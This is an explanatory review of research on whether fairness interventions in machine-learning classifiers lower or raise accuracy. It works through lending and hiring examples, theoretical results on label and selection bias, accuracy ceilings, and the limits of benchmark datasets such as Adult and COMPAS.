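# Do fairness constraints and unfairness penalties improve accuracy? The empirical evidence

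## What the question means and how it is tested

Research on fairness in machine learning studies how predictive models treat different groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white borrowers. A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes to estimate the outcomes of new ones. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If the past records contain unequal treatment, the model can repeat it. Researchers have therefore devised fairness interventions, which change a model's data, training or outputs to reduce differences in how it treats groups.

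Many of those researchers expect an intervention to reduce accuracy, an expectation known as the fairness-accuracy trade-off. Yet some studies report that accuracy stayed the same or rose. These reports are hard to compare because "accuracy" and "fairness" can each refer to several different measurements. A hypothetical bank illustrates these differences.

### One bank, two groups

The bank trains a model only for accuracy, using past borrowers from two groups, A and B. The model scores each applicant and approves everyone above a single cut-off. Researchers compare interventions against this kind of unconstrained model. The bank then tests the model on 200 borrowers it kept out of the training data.

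| Outcome and decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 12 | 16 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 28 | 54 |
| All borrowers | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that match the recorded label, here "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is right about 48 + 28 + 24 + 54 = 154 people out of 200, or 77%. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that repaid, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

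Most studies measure fairness by one of three definitions. Here, Ŷ = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, and G is the group.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Among people who repaid, the model approves 80% in group A (48 of 60) and 60% in group B (24 of 40).
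- Equalized odds: the condition for equal opportunity, plus the same condition for people who defaulted (Y = 0). The model approves 30% of the defaulters in group A (12 of 40) and 10% in group B (6 of 60).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was a poor test. One of their objections was that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate model. A perfect model of the bank's borrowers would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and would therefore fail demographic parity. Closing the gap would require refusing good borrowers in group A or approving defaulters in group B. Either way, the model would make at least 20 mistakes, so no model that satisfies demographic parity can be more than 90% accurate on these 200 cases. The perfect model does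 satisfy equalized odds, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in both groups.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications on fairness interventions. In 123 of them the intervention changes the training data, in 212 it changes the training procedure, and in 56 it adjusts a finished model; 70 combine approaches.

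Reweighing is applied before training. It gives each past case a weight that depends on its group and label, and errors on cases with higher weights count for more. Suppose the bank's training data have the same proportions as the table. If group and repayment were unrelated, half of each group would have repaid, so group B would have 50 repayers instead of 40. Each repayer in group B therefore gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and each repayer in group A gets 50/60 = 0.83.

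During training, the usual method is to add fairness to the quantity that the computer minimises. An ordinary model has adjustable parameters θ, and training searches for the values that make the average loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ for the recorded label and f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's score, and ℓ grows as the score moves away from the label. An unfairness penalty adds a second term:

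minimise L(θ) + λ · U(θ)

U(θ) measures unfairness, for instance as the gap between the average scores of the two groups, and λ sets how much it weighs. With λ = 0 the result is the unconstrained model. A fairness constraint sets a fixed limit δ instead:

minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ δ

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) gives a widely used version in which U is the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the line that separates approvals from refusals. Zafar and colleagues chose it because the ratio of approval rates is very hard to optimise. They also point out that their constraint can be rewritten as a penalty, so the two formulas are more similar than they look. Researchers can train one model for each of many values of λ and draw a curve of accuracy against unfairness, as *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*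 (2024) describes. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other available model beats on both measures.

After training, the bank can leave the model unchanged and use group thresholds, a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a lower cut-off for group B approves 20 more people, of whom 8 repaid and 12 defaulted. The model now approves 32 of the 40 repayers in group B (80%) and 18 of its 60 defaulters (30%). Both rates match those of group A, so equalized odds hold. Correct decisions drop from 154 to 150, and accuracy from 77% to 75%. Separate cut-offs are enough here only because the numbers are convenient. Hardt and colleagues showed that equalized odds may require the lender to decide some cases at random, whereas equal opportunity needs only the separate cut-offs.

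### Why most researchers expect a loss

The bank's two lost points are an instance of a general argument. Let θ* be the parameters with the smallest training loss of all, and θ_F the parameters that training finds under a constraint or a penalty. Since θ* has the smallest loss of any candidate, and θ_F is one of the candidates,

L(θ*) ≤ L(θ_F).

Restricting a search to fewer models cannot improve the best attainable value of the objective being optimized. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) argues that because the constrained models are a subset of all models, the best model probably lies outside that subset. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defines a trade-off as a case where the best accuracy attainable within some fairness limit is strictly lower than the best attainable without it. Restriction alone does not guarantee such a gap, because the two accuracies are equal whenever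 one of the most accurate models already meets the limit.

The idea of a trade-off became an assumption mostly through experiments. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, found that much of the literature performs or cites experiments that suggest a trade-off, adopts the trade-off as its mathematical model, and seldom characterises it in theory. They object that the language of optimisation rules out in advance the possibility that fairness and accuracy agree. That objection seems too strong when applied to the inequality, which holds however it is described, but it is fair when applied to the step from "higher training loss" to "less accurate", which can fail in several places.

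A lender needs a model that is accurate for new borrowers. A model can fit accidents in its training data and then do worse on new people, so engineers routinely add a penalty on complexity, which deliberately raises the training loss and often lowers the error on new cases. A fairness penalty might have the same side effect under conditions that the next section sets out, but that is not its purpose. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) distinguishes the two on this basis, treating a complexity penalty as a means to better prediction on new cases and fairness as a goal in its own right. In experiments with large neural networks on medical images and faces, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that fairness enforced on the training data seldom carried over to test data, and that the penalties could even widen the gaps there.

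Loss and accuracy are also different quantities. Accuracy changes in jumps because it counts correct decisions. Standard training methods cannot handle these jumps, so they minimize a smooth substitute, the loss ℓ. The parameters with the lowest loss may not give the most correct decisions. For many neural networks, nobody can be sure that training has reached the lowest loss, and if it has not, another search could do better.

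The argument also assumes that θ_F is one of the candidates from which θ* was chosen as the best. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats group thresholds as one more restriction on those candidates, applied after the optimisation. But these thresholds use group membership. If the unconstrained model did not have access to it, the adjusted model has extra information, and the inequality does not establish which of the two will be more accurate.

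*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property taxes, presents the case for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If nothing can raise accuracy for the worst-off group, equal error rates require more errors in the better-off group. The argument depends on that condition, and the study also cites work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

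### When the labels or the sample are wrong

So far the bank has assumed that its records are correct. Two kinds of error in them matter here, and *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes both with simple formulas.

Label bias means that some recorded outcomes are wrong, and more often so for one group. Their example is a widely used US health-care algorithm that took the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Since the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, Black patients at a given risk score were sicker on average than white patients. Cooper and Abrams give a lending example, in which lenders marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters. Let p be the true probability that a certain applicant repays, f the chance that the records show a repayer from that group as a defaulter, and u the chance of the opposite error.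 Then

recorded probability = (1 − f) · p + u · (1 − p).

With p = 0.6, f = 0.2 and u = 0, the recorded probability is 0.48, so a model that learns the records perfectly will refuse an applicant who is more likely than not to repay.

Selection bias means that the cases in the dataset do not represent the population, and that the distortion differs by group. Favier and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals. In their formula, selection bias multiplies the odds of a good outcome by a constant that depends on the group. If half the repayers from group B are missing from the data, true odds of 60 to 40 become 30 to 40, and an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying appears to have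 a 43% chance. Lending data has a similar bias because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses this as the selective labels problem.

According to the recorded labels, 12 of the 20 people whom the lower cut-off let in defaulted, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. But if 5 of those 12 had in fact repaid, and all other labels are right, the unconstrained model was wrong to refuse those five, and its true accuracy was 149 out of 200, or 74.5%. Lowering the cut-off would then raise true accuracy by three points, to 155 out of 200, or 77.5%.

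Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved a general result of this type for equal opportunity. If a fair classifier has less than the best accuracy on biased data, there are always "ideal" distributions of the data on which it is both fair and optimal. The result does not establish that the real distribution is one of these, and a lender who assumed it was could excuse any loss of accuracy. Favier and colleagues add that an intervention has to correct the right people. In the health-care case, changing decisions about the wrong patients would move the model further from the truth, even as the gap between the groups shrank. A claim that fairness improved true accuracy therefore needs evidence about the true outcomes.

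### What to ask of a study

An intervention can easily beat a weak model, so the comparison model is the first thing to check. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its fairness-trained model loses 5.2% in accuracy against TabPFNv2.5, a strong recent model for data in tables. It reports no such loss for the same model against logistic regression or XGBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees. Comparing results across papers is even less reliable. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracy reported on one popular dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers, and attributed this to how researchers had prepared and split the data.

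Models can be scored against the recorded labels or against a second set that is closer to the truth. Favier and colleagues tie this choice to the purpose of the intervention. Accuracy on the recorded labels is the right score if fairness is a legal limit and the records are sound, but not if the purpose is to undo bias in the records.

The accuracy measure and the fairness definition also matter. Some studies report the share of correct decisions, while others use balanced accuracy, F1 or AUROC, which weigh errors differently and can move in the opposite direction. Demographic parity capped the bank's accuracy at 90%, while equalized odds imposed no cap. Similarly, *Embracing Contradiction* concludes that requiring parity of outcomes tends to reduce accuracy, while matching error rates often reduces it only slightly.

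Finally, results differ in size and direction. "Accuracy rose", "accuracy did not fall" and "accuracy fell little" are three different findings, but papers often cite them in support of the same conclusion. When Zafar and colleagues report fairness "at a small cost in terms of accuracy", they have found a small trade-off. They also offer a version of their method that looks for the fairest model with no increase in training loss. If a study uses that version and finds accuracy unchanged, the result is largely due to the constraint on loss.

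### The datasets that keep coming back

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. The same three datasets have the highest counts in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025). Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, criticize the field for still relying on them despite their known flaws.

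The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that results depend heavily on that threshold. $50,000 was a high income in 1994, and about 88% of Black people and 89% of women fell below it. An ordinary model is therefore more accurate for these groups than for the whole sample, because "no" is nearly always right. With a threshold of around $25,000, demographic parity reduced accuracy far more than it did near $50,000.

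The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial risk tool of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. As Fabris and colleagues stress, the labels record new arrests, which depend on where and whom officers police, so label bias could affect every result on this dataset.

German Credit has only 1,000 borrowers, from 1973 to 1975. It includes only people who received a loan, and a coding error makes it impossible to recover their sex, although many papers use sex as the protected group. About 70% of the cases are good credits, so a model that approves everybody is about 70% accurate. Han and colleagues got about 75% from an ordinary model, with a standard deviation of two points across random splits of the data, so a one-point gain may be due to chance.

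Ding and colleagues built the census tasks to replace the Adult dataset. The tasks use American Community Survey data to predict income, employment, public health insurance coverage, moving house and travel time to work. The 2018 version of the income task has 1,664,500 people, enough to make a half-point difference in accuracy meaningful. Logistic regression reaches 77.1% accuracy on this task and boosted decision trees reach 79.7%, so the choice of comparison model changes accuracy by about 2.6 points before any fairness intervention.

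## When theory says a fairness constraint can raise accuracy

Suppose a lender knew each applicant's exact chance of repayment, p(x, a), given the person's features x and group a. The most accurate rule based on this information would be to approve everyone for whom p(x, a) is at least one half. For applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, for example, approval is the right decision 70% of the time, compared with 30% for refusal. This rule is called the Bayes-optimal classifier, and its error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over the population.

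No classifier trained under a fairness constraint can therefore be more accurate than the Bayes-optimal classifier on the population that supplies the labels. This limit is stronger than the one on training loss because it applies to accuracy itself. If a study reports that a constraint raised accuracy, the gain must have come from one of four other sources. The lender may have too little data to estimate p(x, a) well, in which case a fairness penalty can help by reducing overfitting. The comparison model may be poorly trained or too simple. The study may use a measure such as balanced accuracy, for which a cut-off of one half is often not the best. Finally, the labels or the people in the test may differ from those in the training data. Theorists have studied this last source the most, since it can produce a gain even with unlimited data and perfect training.

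A change in the mix of people is the simpler case. Suppose the lender must use one rule for both groups and has two to choose from. The first is right for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and the second is right for 80% of each. If group B makes up 20% of the training data, the first rule is 84% accurate overall and the second is 80% accurate, so ordinary training picks the first. If group B then makes up half of the people who apply, the first rule's accuracy falls to 75% and the second's stays at 80%. A constraint requiring equal accuracy for both groups would have picked the second rule, which is better for the new applicants. Ordinary training on data weighted to match the new applicants would also have picked it, so this gain does not require a fairness constraint.

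### Successes that are missing or mislabelled

Wrong labels are harder to repair, because the lender may not know which ones are wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out a case in which an ordinary model learns the wrong rule from biased records and a fairness constraint corrects it. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a search that always finds the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, so small samples and poor training can't explain the result.

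Take an employer who predicts which applicants will succeed in a job. Call the people whom the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts "qualified". The model rests on these assumptions:

- The same share of each group is qualified.
- Qualified people fail with probability e, and unqualified people succeed with the same probability e. These exceptions are random, and e is the same in both groups.
- Group A's records are accurate. Group B, a share r of all applicants, has biased records.
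- The features that mark someone as qualified may differ between the groups. Otherwise the employer could learn the rule from group A's records and apply it to everyone.

The first two assumptions together imply that the groups have equal base rates.

Bias enters group B's records in two ways. Under-representation bias removes cases, so that each success stays in the data with probability β₊ and each failure with probability β₋. Labelling bias then turns each remaining success into a recorded failure with probability ν. Both processes affect group B's successes at random, regardless of their features.

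Either one can mislead a model trained for accuracy alone. Blum and Stangl give an example with e = 1/3, where two of every three qualified people succeed. If only a third of group B's successes stay in the data, failures outnumber successes by three to two even among its qualified members. The rule that makes the fewest errors on this data rejects everyone in group B.

### A thousand applicants

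In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 are in group B. Half of each group is qualified. Among qualified applicants, 80% succeed, and among unqualified applicants, 20% do. The records wrongly list half of group B's successes as failures.

| Applicants | Number | True successes | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Group A, unqualified | 400 | 80 | 80 |
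| Group B, qualified | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Group B, unqualified | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The unconstrained model accepts the qualified people in group A, because 80% of them succeed. It is right about 320 of the people it accepts and 320 of those it rejects. In group B, only 40% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified are recorded as successes, so the model rejects everyone. According to the records, that is correct for 150 of the 200 people, so the model's recorded accuracy is (640 + 150)/1,000 = 79%. But only 100 people in group B actually fail, so its true accuracy is (640 + 100)/1,000 = 74%.

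Now the employer requires equal opportunity and checks it on the records. The unconstrained model fails because it accepts 80% of the recorded successes in group A and none in group B. A model that rejects all of group B can pass only by also rejecting all of group A, which would mean 240 fewer correct decisions there. Accepting the qualified in group B means only 20 fewer, judged by the recorded labels. The constrained model therefore accepts the qualified in both groups, and so accepts 80% of the recorded successes in each (320 of 400 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B).

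On the recorded labels, it is right about 640 people in group A and 40 + 90 = 130 in group B, which gives 77%. On the true labels, it is right about 640 in group A and 80 + 80 = 160 in group B, which gives 80%, the highest accuracy possible in this population. Accuracy measured on the recorded labels would therefore fall by two points, even though accuracy on the true labels had risen by six.

The general result has two conditions. The first ensures that the constrained model does not reject everyone:

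(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₊(1 − 2ν) − eβ₋] > 0

The first term measures what accepting the qualified gains in group A, and the second measures what it appears to gain or lose in group B. In the example they are 0.48 and −0.04. The sum, 0.44, multiplied by the 500 qualified applicants gives 220 correct decisions, which is the 240 gained in group A less the 20 lost in group B. The second condition ensures in the same way that the model does not accept everyone:

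(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₋ − eβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

So group A has to be large enough, and its outcomes predictable enough, to outweigh the errors in group B's records. If group B is at most a third of the applicants and e is below 1/4, both conditions hold however strong the bias is, unless every success is lost or mislabelled. With the numbers in the example, equal opportunity would stop working once group B made up 75% of the applicants.

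### Why equalized odds fails where equal opportunity works

Group B has too few recorded successes, but those recorded are a random sample of its true successes. The acceptance rate among them is therefore correct, and equal opportunity uses only that rate.

Equalized odds also uses the recorded failures, and 50 of the 150 in group B actually succeeded. The best rule accepts 60 of those 150, or 40%, compared with 80 of 400, or 20%, in group A, so it violates equalized odds on the recorded labels. To satisfy the constraint, the model has to be made worse in group A, accepting about 93% of the qualified and 27% of the unqualified. Its accuracy is then 69% on the recorded labels and 72% on the true ones, two points below the unconstrained model, even though equal opportunity completely repairs this kind of bias.

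If half of group B's successes were missing instead of mislabelled, all its recorded failures would be real. The best rule would accept 20 of those 100 people, the same 20% as in group A, and equalized odds would work too. Blum and Stangl compare three interventions:

| Intervention | Missing cases | Mislabelled successes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Finds the best rule under the two conditions | Finds the best rule under the two conditions | Finds the best rule under the two conditions |
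| Equalized odds | Finds it under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighing | Finds it | Finds it | Fails |

In the example, reweighing gives each recorded success in group B a weight of 3, which raises the share of successes in group B to match group A's. Qualified people in group B then count as 120 successes and 60 failures, and unqualified people as 30 successes and 90 failures, so the model accepts only the qualified.

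Reweighing can miss two biases that occur together. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and exactly those people succeed. Out of 240 people in group B, 60 succeed and 180 fail. If two thirds of the failures are missing from the data and half of the successes are recorded as failures, the data contain 30 successes and 90 failures. The success rate is still one quarter, so reweighing changes nothing. But half of the qualified people are now recorded as failures, so the model has no reason to accept qualified people.

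Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate for both biases, but that seems too harsh for mislabelled successes. Mislabelling does not change the features, so the best rule in the example still accepts half of each group. Among rules that accept half of each group, it is also the most accurate on the recorded labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which demographic parity finds the best rule, and the thousand applicants meet them. The conditions also cover missing cases, but apparently only if the employer measures acceptance rates on all applicants, not just those who remain in the records.

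Sharma and Deshpande also prove that the two conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and that they remain sufficient when the chance of an exception varies from person to person up to a limit below one half. Their proof shows that the result depends heavily on a convenient feature of the model, a gap in people's chances of success. In the example, nobody's chance lies between 20% and 80%. Equal opportunity moves each group's cut-off away from one half, but any cut-off inside that range accepts the same people.

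Real applicants' chances of success span the whole scale. If the same were true in this model, equal opportunity could not find the exact best rule when successes are mislabelled, though it might still come closer than the unconstrained model. Sharma and Deshpande offer two ways round this. One is to let the model abstain on uncertain cases, which recreates the gap. The other is to assume that the best rule is fair and stays the best when the probabilities change slightly. This is a strong assumption about the people for whom the decision is hardest.

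### A fair world behind the data

Favier and colleagues ask the same question more generally. Their fair world framework assumes that a fairness criterion holds in an unobservable world, and that a biased process generates the available data from that world. The aim is a model that is accurate in the fair world. Fairness and accuracy are compatible there by assumption, so the remaining question is whether an intervention on the biased data leads to that model.

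They consider two criteria. Under statistical parity, the groups have equal true base rates. Under "We're All Equal", two people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome regardless of their group, but the groups may have different features.

Label bias makes the recorded probability a linear function of the true probability, without changing the features. Selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant and also changes who is in the data. If successes are left out, people with promising features are left out more often because they succeed more often.

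For that reason, an employer who minimises a fairness measure on biased data can miss the fair model. With half of its successes missing, group B has 150 people left in the records, of whom 60 are qualified. The best rule accepts 40% of those 150 people and 50% of group A. It satisfies demographic parity among all applicants but has a 10-point gap in the records. Favier and colleagues prove a more general result for models that output probabilities. If the true base rates are equal and selection bias has removed some successes from only one group, the correct model has a gap in average scores on the biased data, however large the dataset. The only exception is when the features are unrelated to the outcome.

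Forcing the gap to zero lowers accuracy here. In these records, 67% of the qualified and 11% of the unqualified in group B succeed, so the unconstrained model already finds the best rule. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity on the records is to also accept a sixth of group B's unqualified applicants, which lowers true accuracy from 80% to 79%. Demographic parity is therefore the wrong constraint to impose on the records, even though the groups really are equal in this example and parity correctly describes the fair world.

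Dutta and colleagues also describe ideal distributions under which there is no trade-off, but in their model the labels are correct and the features are noisier for one group. In their example, test scores in the privileged group centre on 0 for unsuccessful applicants and 4 for successful ones. In the other group they centre on 1 and 4. All have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group succeeds. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other, with error rates of about 2.3% and 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 means the test rejects the same share of successful applicants in both groups, but it raises the less privileged group's error rate to about 9.1%, because nearly 16% of its unsuccessful applicants now pass.

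If that group's unsuccessful applicants scored around 0 instead of 1, a cut-off of 2 would be the best one and the trade-off would vanish. The same rule can therefore be optimal under this ideal distribution and reduce accuracy under the real one, where an employer who lowers the cut-off today still accepts people who will fail. Dutta and colleagues point out that other ideal distributions could fit the same rule. As a practical remedy, they propose collecting more features, which helps whenever the new features carry information about the outcome that the old ones lack. In the example, a modest second test would cut the less privileged group's error from 6.7% to about 5.7%.

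### Ceilings on the recorded labels

Several results point the other way, and most of them take the recorded labels as correct. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. For exact equalized odds it is

accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) · min(d_A, d_B)

Here α is the share of positive labels, and d_A is the largest gap between true positive rate and false positive rate that any rule can achieve in group A. The ceiling for everyone therefore depends on the group whose outcomes are harder to predict. The researchers estimated the ceilings for three datasets, with race as the protected attribute. The Law School dataset covers applicants to US law schools, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam.

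| Dataset | No constraint | Gaps of up to 5 points | Exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 80.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Law School | 81.4% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| Adult | 91.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |

The first and last columns give ceilings on accuracy, and a model may fall well short of either one, so the drop between them doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose to fairness. The true ceilings may also be higher than these estimates, because Zhong and Tandon used small neural networks that yield a lower bound on each distance.

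The bound also depends on which labels are used to compute it. For the thousand applicants with mislabelled successes, α is 0.45 on the recorded labels and group B has the smaller distance, 0.4, so the ceiling is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 73%. On the true labels, α is 0.5 and both distances are 0.6, so the ceiling is 80%, which the best rule reaches. The bound does not conflict with Blum and Stangl's theorem because the two concern accuracy on different labels.

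Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, derive conditions that a classifier must meet to maximise accuracy and equalized odds at once. They conclude that classifiers will seldom meet them on real data, so a trade-off is unavoidable in practice. The theorem supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because one of its alternative conditions is equalized odds itself. How often the most accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds has to be measured on real data, and their experiments use synthetic data.

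A bound leaves open how close a model can get to it. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best achievable trade-off directly. Their method needs only each person's group and a soft label, meaning a probability of a positive outcome in place of a yes or no. For demographic parity, the best rule under a constraint has the cut-offs

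1/2 + λ/(2π₁) in one group and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) in the other,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population and λ sets the strength of the correction. For each λ the method computes the expected error and the remaining gap between the groups, and together these points trace the Pareto frontier. At λ = 0 both cut-offs are one half, which is the Bayes-optimal classifier again. Every other point on the frontier has at least as much error.

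Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on CIFAR-10H (images that many people have labelled) and on Adult. Their frontier had lower error than the curves of every competing method except one, which optimises a different quantity. Many of the competing methods had error well above the Bayes error even when the fairness requirement was too loose to have an effect. If a study uses one of these loosely constrained models as its baseline, a fairness intervention could improve accuracy without contradicting any theorem.

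The estimate depends on the quality of the soft labels. For the Adult dataset, they come from a logistic regression, so a stronger model might exceed the estimated limit. Any bias in the labels would also carry over into the estimate. With the recorded probabilities of the thousand applicants, the method would give 79% as the best possible accuracy and show a loss for the rule that is right 80% of the time.

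Limited data is another reason a trained model misses the frontier. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single linear model that serves two groups, with fairness defined as equal prediction error. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, then estimates the model from a finite sample. Under those weights, the estimated model always does worse than the model the planner was aiming for, and the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the group sample sizes.

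Estimating a model from a sample may raise one group's error and lower the other's, even when the overall loss is small. A small sample can therefore make a model look fairer or less fair than it was designed to be, which is one reason to distrust small gains on small datasets. Fallah and colleagues recommend choosing carefully how many people to sample from each group. The two samples should be closer to equal in size if the groups differ greatly in how features relate to outcomes and the planner does not already know how the features are distributed.

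### Are the true labels fair?

The predicted accuracy gains depend on the assumption that the true labels, or the best rule for predicting them, satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. Jiang and Nachum (2019) state this as their first assumption in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows, and show that training on reweighted data then amounts to training on the true labels.

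The addition is quite specific. For demographic parity, it implies that bias multiplies the odds of success by a single constant within each group. Random mislabelling does not do that. Among the thousand applicants, it divided the odds by 6 for qualified applicants in group B and by 2.25 for unqualified ones.

Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for others, such as certain crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In lending or hiring, past disadvantage may have affected both the records and people's actual ability to repay or do the job, in which case the true base rates differ.

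We can work out how much that matters for the thousand applicants by reducing the number of qualified people in group B and keeping everything else the same, including the mislabelling of half of group B's successes. The best rule is right for 80% of people in every row.

| Share of group B that is qualified | True accuracy, unconstrained | True accuracy, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
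| 40% | 75.2% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

With 30% qualified, the best rule accepts 63% of the successes in group B and 80% in group A, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity. The constrained model closes the gap by rejecting about a fifth of the qualified people in group A. The six-point gain becomes a loss of one and a half points, even though the labels are just as biased. Moderate differences in base rates shrink the constraint's benefit, and larger ones reverse it.

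The employer cannot tell from the records alone which case applies. Suppose that group B's records in the original example are accurate, and that its qualified members succeed only 40% of the time. The employer would see the same numbers, and equal opportunity would produce the same model. But the constraint would now lower true accuracy by two points, from 79% to 77%.

Favier and colleagues provide tests that can at least rule some premises out. If label bias has distorted a world with equal base rates, then for each group the common base rate must lie between

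1 − P(−)/max P(−|x) and P(+)/max P(+|x),

where P(+) and P(−) are the group's recorded shares of good and bad outcomes, and each maximum is taken over the possible features x. In one of their invented datasets, every man with a doctorate has a good outcome and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a bad one. That fixes the men's true base rate at 71%. The women's records allow anything from 27% to 41%. The ranges do not overlap, so label bias in a world with equal base rates cannot have produced the data.

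A dataset can pass the test even if the groups' true base rates differ. The thousand applicants pass with any common base rate from 37.5% to 62.5%, but they would also pass if group B's records were accurate. To tell the two cases apart, the employer would have to find out what happened to the 150 people in group B whom the records show as failures. Fifty of them succeeded if the labels are biased in the way the example supposes, and none did if the records are accurate.

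## What reviews say and what large benchmarks found

The employer in the previous example could settle the matter by finding out what happened to 150 people. Researchers who test fairness interventions can rarely do that, so most score their models against the recorded labels. They usually conclude that fairness reduces accuracy on those labels. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, describe the trade-off as "generally accepted as ubiquitous" and add that its strength depends on the application.

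Their main reason is that a fairness requirement adds a constraint to training. They also cite Menon and Williamson (2018), who showed that the trade-off grows with the correlation between group membership and the outcome. It should therefore be small where the groups have similar base rates.

The review also lists exceptions to the trade-off. Langenberg and colleagues (2023) found that on datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes, models became fairer as they became more accurate. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes in every group, which leaves less room for a gap between groups, but it doesn't follow that closing the gap with a fairness intervention makes a model more accurate. In the other exceptions, accuracy fell little or not at all.

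Many studies support the consensus, but their experiments are similar. Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications, 324 of which included experiments. Of these 324, 77% used the Adult dataset, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit. Although 81 datasets were available, the average publication used 2.7, and 59 of the datasets appeared in only one or two publications. About 70% of the publications tested their intervention on a single type of model, most often logistic regression. The survey counted 109 fairness measures, but 45% of the publications used just one. Only 143 of the 324 stated how many times they repeated the experiment on different splits of the data.

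Hundreds of experiments on Adult share whatever is peculiar to that dataset, so they are not independent tests. Heavy use of Adult may have made the trade-off look smaller than it is elsewhere, because Ding and colleagues found that demographic parity reduced accuracy far less with an income threshold near Adult's $50,000 than with one near $25,000. By July 2022, when the survey's search ended, only three publications had used the newer census tasks.

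### Does the question assume its answer?

Cooper and Abrams think the problem is more basic than the choice of datasets. If unfair decisions in the past shaped the labels, a model scores well partly by repeating that unfairness. The trade-off is then between fairness and past unfairness, which they call tautological. They also point out that many papers contradict themselves by citing biased labels as a reason to intervene, then treating the same labels as the truth when measuring how much accuracy the intervention lost.

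They also object to the vocabulary, because researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever about the cost of accuracy, so only fairness has to be justified. They reject Dutta and colleagues' recommendation to collect more features about the disadvantaged group, because in the United States these groups already live under more surveillance than others and collecting more data would add to it. They propose that researchers state their assumptions about history and fairness as openly as their mathematical ones, then vary those assumptions and check whether the conclusions still hold.

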